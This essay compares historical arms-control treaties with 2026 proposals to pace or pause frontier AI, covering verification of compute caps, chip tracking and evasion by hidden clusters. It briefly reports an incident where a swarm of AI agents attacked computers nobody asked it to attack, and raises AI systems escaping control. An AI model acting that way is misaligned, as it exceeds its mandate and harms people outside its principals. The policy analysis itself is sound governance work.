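Other cases in the table also fit this pattern. The INF Treaty left both sides with similar missiles at sea and in the air, and each nuclear test ban left the superpowers another way to check their designs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits too, because it restrained everyone except the five powers that already had the bomb.

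In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap battleships, stop most new construction and limit the size of any replacements. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, even though the battleship was the main measure of naval power when the treaty was signed and no other ship could do the same job. The treaty slowed the battleship's development for about 14 years, but each power kept a fleet of battleships, so none gave up the technology. Some of the competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty left unlimited in number.

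Another of Emery-Xu and colleagues' claims, that major powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring, is too strong. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors had the same right at a plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows international inspectors into military sites and private chemical plants in every member state, including the United States, Russia and China. Both treaties restricted weapons that had substitutes, so the main claim still holds.

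The claim survives partly because "substitute" is a loose term. Any state that gives up a weapon must defend itself some other way, and in hindsight that other way will look like a substitute. Maas describes a similar mistake, in which people conclude that an abandoned technology can't have mattered much. A fair test would judge a weapon by what its owners thought of it before they signed. By that standard germ weapons still fit the claim, because British and American officials had already dismissed them. Missile defence fits less well, because both superpowers were spending heavily on it when they agreed to limit it.

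The claim also rests on few attempts, because major powers have seldom tried to ban a weapon they considered irreplaceable. They came closest at Reykjavik in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its missile-defence research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

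## What the record implies for a coordinated AI slowdown

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on how much research to forbid. Proposals to slow AI face the same difficulty, because most of what they would slow is research. These proposals have so far come mainly from people who work at AI companies, and no international agreement limits how fast AI advances.

### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

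In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might design their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Quartz reported that Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. According to Scientific American, Anthropic offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said the leading laboratories would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), took it seriously as an attempt at arms control and expected it to be difficult.

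On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without necessarily stopping it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI researcher Shengjia Zhao commented that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

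Supporters of pacing still lack a shared definition of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear in a country or worldwide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because that summer a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. He wanted every frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries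 would then agree on standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes four possible international agreements, which Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. The second is an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The third is a "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves. The hardest is full pacing or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

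Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself, but said this did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Some critics saw a commercial motive. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone, with a waiver from antitrust law. He may be right, but a commercial motive doesn't make an agreement ineffective. Large CFC producers also saw an advantage in the Montreal Protocol.

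### What binds anyone

The Trump administration resisted the idea of a slowdown because it prefers light regulation and wants to stay ahead of China. On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, promising internal monitoring, technical controls, outside audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary and leave room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

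The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the White House. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each is also to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these promises limits how fast a company may improve its models, and no foreign government is a party.

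International commitments are even thinner. In a June working paper from the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms-control agreement between the United States and China (Ferguson 2026). In September, when China's president made a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the hotline itself did not limit any weapons. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the American and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to prepare ways of checking compliance with a future agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has long supported global governance of AI, but he cannot make states negotiate it.

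In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes American legislation that would include a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will start with 14 days. The company has also delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

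The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that AI is six generations of models away from a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, since a company can keep working with its previous model while it waits.

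### Two designs for a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the stricter design. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. The institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

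The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models that companies have already surpassed. Governments would trace existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth.

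Better software can make up for fewer chips, so the draft also restricts research on AI methods. Governments would police these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against outsiders, and could disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist.

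*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) considers how such an agreement should end. Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have capped the computing power used in training, and that little except reputation makes them comply. He looks for conditions under which they could safely raise the cap. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked before. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive while AI is still dangerous. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict.

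Finke recommends a fixed period, with the parties creating an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for moving on. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the parties would need time to respond if an outsider began to build one.

### The precedents behind the designs

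Scher's team cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for preventing a weapon's development, but the protocol bans only use and transfer, so its members may still develop the weapon. The US Army did abandon its laser rifle during the negotiations, which is some evidence that an agreement can stop work it allows. However, the army had little interest in that weapon, whereas AI companies strongly want better models.

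Some treaties are closer legal precedents for an AI slowdown because they restricted development or testing. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids development outright, the ABM Treaty forbade the development of mobile and space-based missile defences, and the INF Treaty forbade flight tests. These precedents are also less reassuring, because the Soviet Union secretly violated the convention and the United States withdrew from both missile treaties.

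Finke surveyed eight agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. Most specify only how a dissatisfied member may leave. Scientists have come closer to doing so. Those who began the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research had already planned a conference to decide what should follow, and the 2015 summit on gene editing set a condition, though nobody can measure it. Finke's plan sensibly starts with a date and leaves the harder choice of a condition for later, but the parties may never agree on one.

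### Could other governments see a large training run?

A frontier data centre is about as hard to hide as a large nuclear test, because it may use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Limits on bombers between the world wars faced the same problem, because factories that built airliners could also build bombers.

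Smaller training runs are harder to detect. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about 230 of them running at half speed could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 100 days. They would cost around $7 million and fit in one room. By 2025 the largest known training runs had used more than a hundred times that limit. A limit high enough to check easily would therefore allow very capable models, and lowering it to restrict more of them would make it much easier to evade. Similarly, seismometers could check compliance with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but that limit did little to restrain warhead designers.

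Scher's team tries to avoid this problem by counting chips instead of training runs. In theory this works, because sixteen H100s at half speed would need about four years to reach the banned level of training compute, though only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. In practice, governments would have to find the chips that companies have already bought and keep track of them.

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what the chips are being used for. The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access at first. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and safety, which kept Iraq from admitting inspectors freely, would be severe here, because the same data centre may hold military work, customers' files and the trained models themselves. To address this, the draft proposes tamper-resistant devices on the chips that would report only what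 kind of work they were doing. The INF Treaty offers a modest precedent. American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory used an X-ray machine to check that departing missiles were of a permitted type and not the similar-looking banned one. But they were checking an object's size, which is much simpler than identifying a computation.

### Would a limit on computing power move effort into algorithms?

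Finke thinks a cap on computing power would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. A rough calculation shows how much a cap might still slow progress. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful each year, which is close to some estimates of recent trends. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If an agreement froze the computing power of the largest runs while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computing power would only triple each year, and five years of progress would take almost twelve.

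That is a large delay but not a halt, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The cap might also slow work on algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new ones. But companies that could no longer make progress by adding chips would have more reason to invest in better algorithms.

Past agreements often shifted effort to alternatives. Navies that could not build battleships built cruisers, and weapons laboratories that could not test warheads learned to simulate them. The Montreal Protocol caused a burst of research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. A cap on computing power could similarly lead developers to compensate with better algorithms, which the agreement would need to prevent.

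This is why the draft also restricts research, where the record is least helpful. Scher's team would have to define forbidden research more clearly than the Biological Weapons Convention defines development, even though the same method may make an AI model both safer and more capable.

Chips could also accumulate during a slowdown, as *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes. A company that kept buying chips to serve its customers could use them for training as soon as an agreement ended. The United States was in much the same position when it left the INF Treaty, because it had kept making missiles like the banned ones for its ships.

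### Is there a safer substitute?

Firms that gave up CFCs could sell other coolants, which still kept their customers' refrigerators cold. AI has a partial equivalent. The draft would let people keep using today's models, so a hospital or bank would lose future improvements but keep what it already had. Chip makers could keep selling to those running the models. Narrow systems, built for one task such as designing medicines, might meet some of the remaining demand.

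Governments are harder to satisfy, because an older model is no replacement if they think the next generation will decide who leads the world economy or wins a war. Frontier AI may be the hardest test yet of Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim about military technologies without substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol also suggests how an agreement might encourage safety research. Companies developed substitutes because the treaty guaranteed them a market. If a cap on training rose only after AI passed a safety test, every company that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to fund safety research. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the condition whatever its purpose, so they might also try to pass the test without making AI safer.

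### Could secret work continue?

A secret AI project would have some advantages over the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Secrecy makes it harder to pass on hands-on skills, but much of what an AI project produces is software, which people can copy perfectly. And as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about a project and be able to expose it. Even the Soviet programme, with perhaps tens of thousands of staff, had no senior defector until 1989.

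Large-scale cheating would be easier to catch in AI than it was in biology, provided that governments knew where the chips had gone. A small culture of germs can be grown into a large one, but chips cannot be multiplied this way. Matching the frontier would take tens or hundreds of thousands of them, along with the electricity to run them. Small-scale cheating would become more dangerous over time, because better algorithms would let a hidden cluster do more each year.

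### Two readings of the record

Berkowitz, a sceptic, finds it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves when so much money is at stake, especially if they can't be sure that competitors will do the same. The CFC case shows that governments can close a profitable market, and that companies may accept the change if the rule binds every competitor. But CFCs were only one of their makers' many products, while Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except AI.

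The second objection is the rivalry between the United States and China. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Relations between the United States and Japan were also tense when they agreed to limit their battleships in 1922. But each navy kept a fleet, and no power had to fear that a rival's next ship would make its entire fleet obsolete.

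Some advocates think the United States could safely slow AI development first. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. The United States cannot rely on other countries to follow its example, since the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme soon after Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969. But unlike the Soviet programme, Chinese AI depends partly on American progress.

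The third objection is that nobody can verify a limit. Governments could limit only what they can check, as they did in 1963 when they left underground nuclear tests out of the test ban, but a partial limit on AI might also leave developers a way to continue.

Supporters reply that AI depends on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Sandberg noted that the nuclear powers had some success restricting materials and equipment, even though they lost control of the basic knowledge. The CFC-11 violation shows the limit of supply controls. Chinese workshops made the banned gas because it was cheap and the ingredients were available. Similarly, a treaty could restrict chips only until China or someone else could make enough good ones without foreign help.

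*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI. Supporters of such an agreement also count on shared fear. Finke assumes that the governments in his scenario would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. As evidence he cites a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from both countries, but they were mostly scientists and executives, not ministers. Even when leaders have been afraid, their agreements have been modest. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and the treaty he signed the following year moved testing underground without slowing it.

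The last argument is that bitter rivals have made agreements before. The blog Continuations answers the objection about mistrust by noting that the Americans and Soviets did not trust each other either. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* credits verification technology with making their nuclear agreements possible. This is mostly right, but the technology also determined what the agreements covered. The superpowers limited silos, bombers and large explosions because they could observe them. Research on AI verification is therefore worthwhile even for people who doubt that an agreement is near, since negotiators will probably be able to restrict only what that research lets them check.

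### Where nuclear analogies mislead

Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers, and then each fitted more warheads to its missiles. A limit on how quickly models improve would restrict quality, which the missile treaties mostly did not do.

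Deterrence also gave the superpowers a place to stop. Once each could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, extra warheads added little, so they gave up little by accepting a cap. Nobody has identified a similar stopping point for AI. A government that believes a short lead could become permanent will see even a small concession as dangerous.

An American president could stop nuclear tests by giving an order to government laboratories. Private companies make AI, so to slow it he would need laws that bind several of the world's richest firms, and the Chinese government would have to restrain its own. The Montreal Protocol is the better model here, because each government had to regulate private firms and could expect foreign competitors to face the same rules.

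The comparison with nuclear weapons overstates the difficulty of an agreement in one respect. A stored bomb mainly threatens other countries, but an AI system that escapes control could first harm the country that built it. States have more reason to restrain themselves when their own people are in danger. Similarly, scientists accepted the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research partly because an escaped germ would have infected their own laboratories. That incentive helps only if leaders believe they could lose control, and many of them fear losing the race more.

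### Which rungs of Amodei's ladder have a precedent?

| Rung | Nearest precedents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Biological Weapons Convention; blinding laser protocol | Most states complied; the Soviet Union broke the convention |
| Testing models before release | Rules for assessing ocean fertilisation projects (2010); shared safety standards for aircraft (1944) | Scientists hardly used the first; the second are routine |
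| Speed limit on self-improving AI | Limits on battleships (1922) and on the size of nuclear tests (1974) | Both lasted for years, and designers improved their weapons within them |
| Full pacing or a pause | Nuclear testing pause (1958–61); recombinant DNA pause (1974–75) | The first lasted almost three years, the second about seven months |

The least demanding option, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, has good precedents because it would restrict little. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to make these weapons by any method, including with AI. A new agreement could still be useful if it made governments require AI companies to refuse requests for help making them, but it would slow hardly any research.

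Civil aviation is a better precedent than arms control, which offers no example of rivals testing each other's products before release. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official, told the Associated Press that AI should aim for the safety record of airlines. Since 1944 an international convention has obliged its members to accept one another's certificates for aircraft that meet common minimum standards. Airlines complied because they wanted access to foreign markets. AI companies also want foreign customers, which makes a similar arrangement the most promising option for anyone hoping to do more than restate existing bans. However, no test of whether a model is safe is as reliable as the tests engineers use on aircraft wings.

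The speed limit has only partial precedents. Governments have limited the size of ships and explosions, but they have never agreed to limit the pace of research. A waiting period is simpler to define than a ban on a kind of research, though. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-level access, so they could in principle confirm that it keeps to its 14-day waiting period. China's government would want to verify compliance itself, and would have to offer the United States the same access to Chinese laboratories.

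The nuclear testing pause of 1958 is the closest case for the top rung, because rival powers stopped an activity they valued. It had no inspections and no treaty text, and both sides continued their weapons work while it lasted. Rival governments have never sustained a halt to research on a technology they both wanted.
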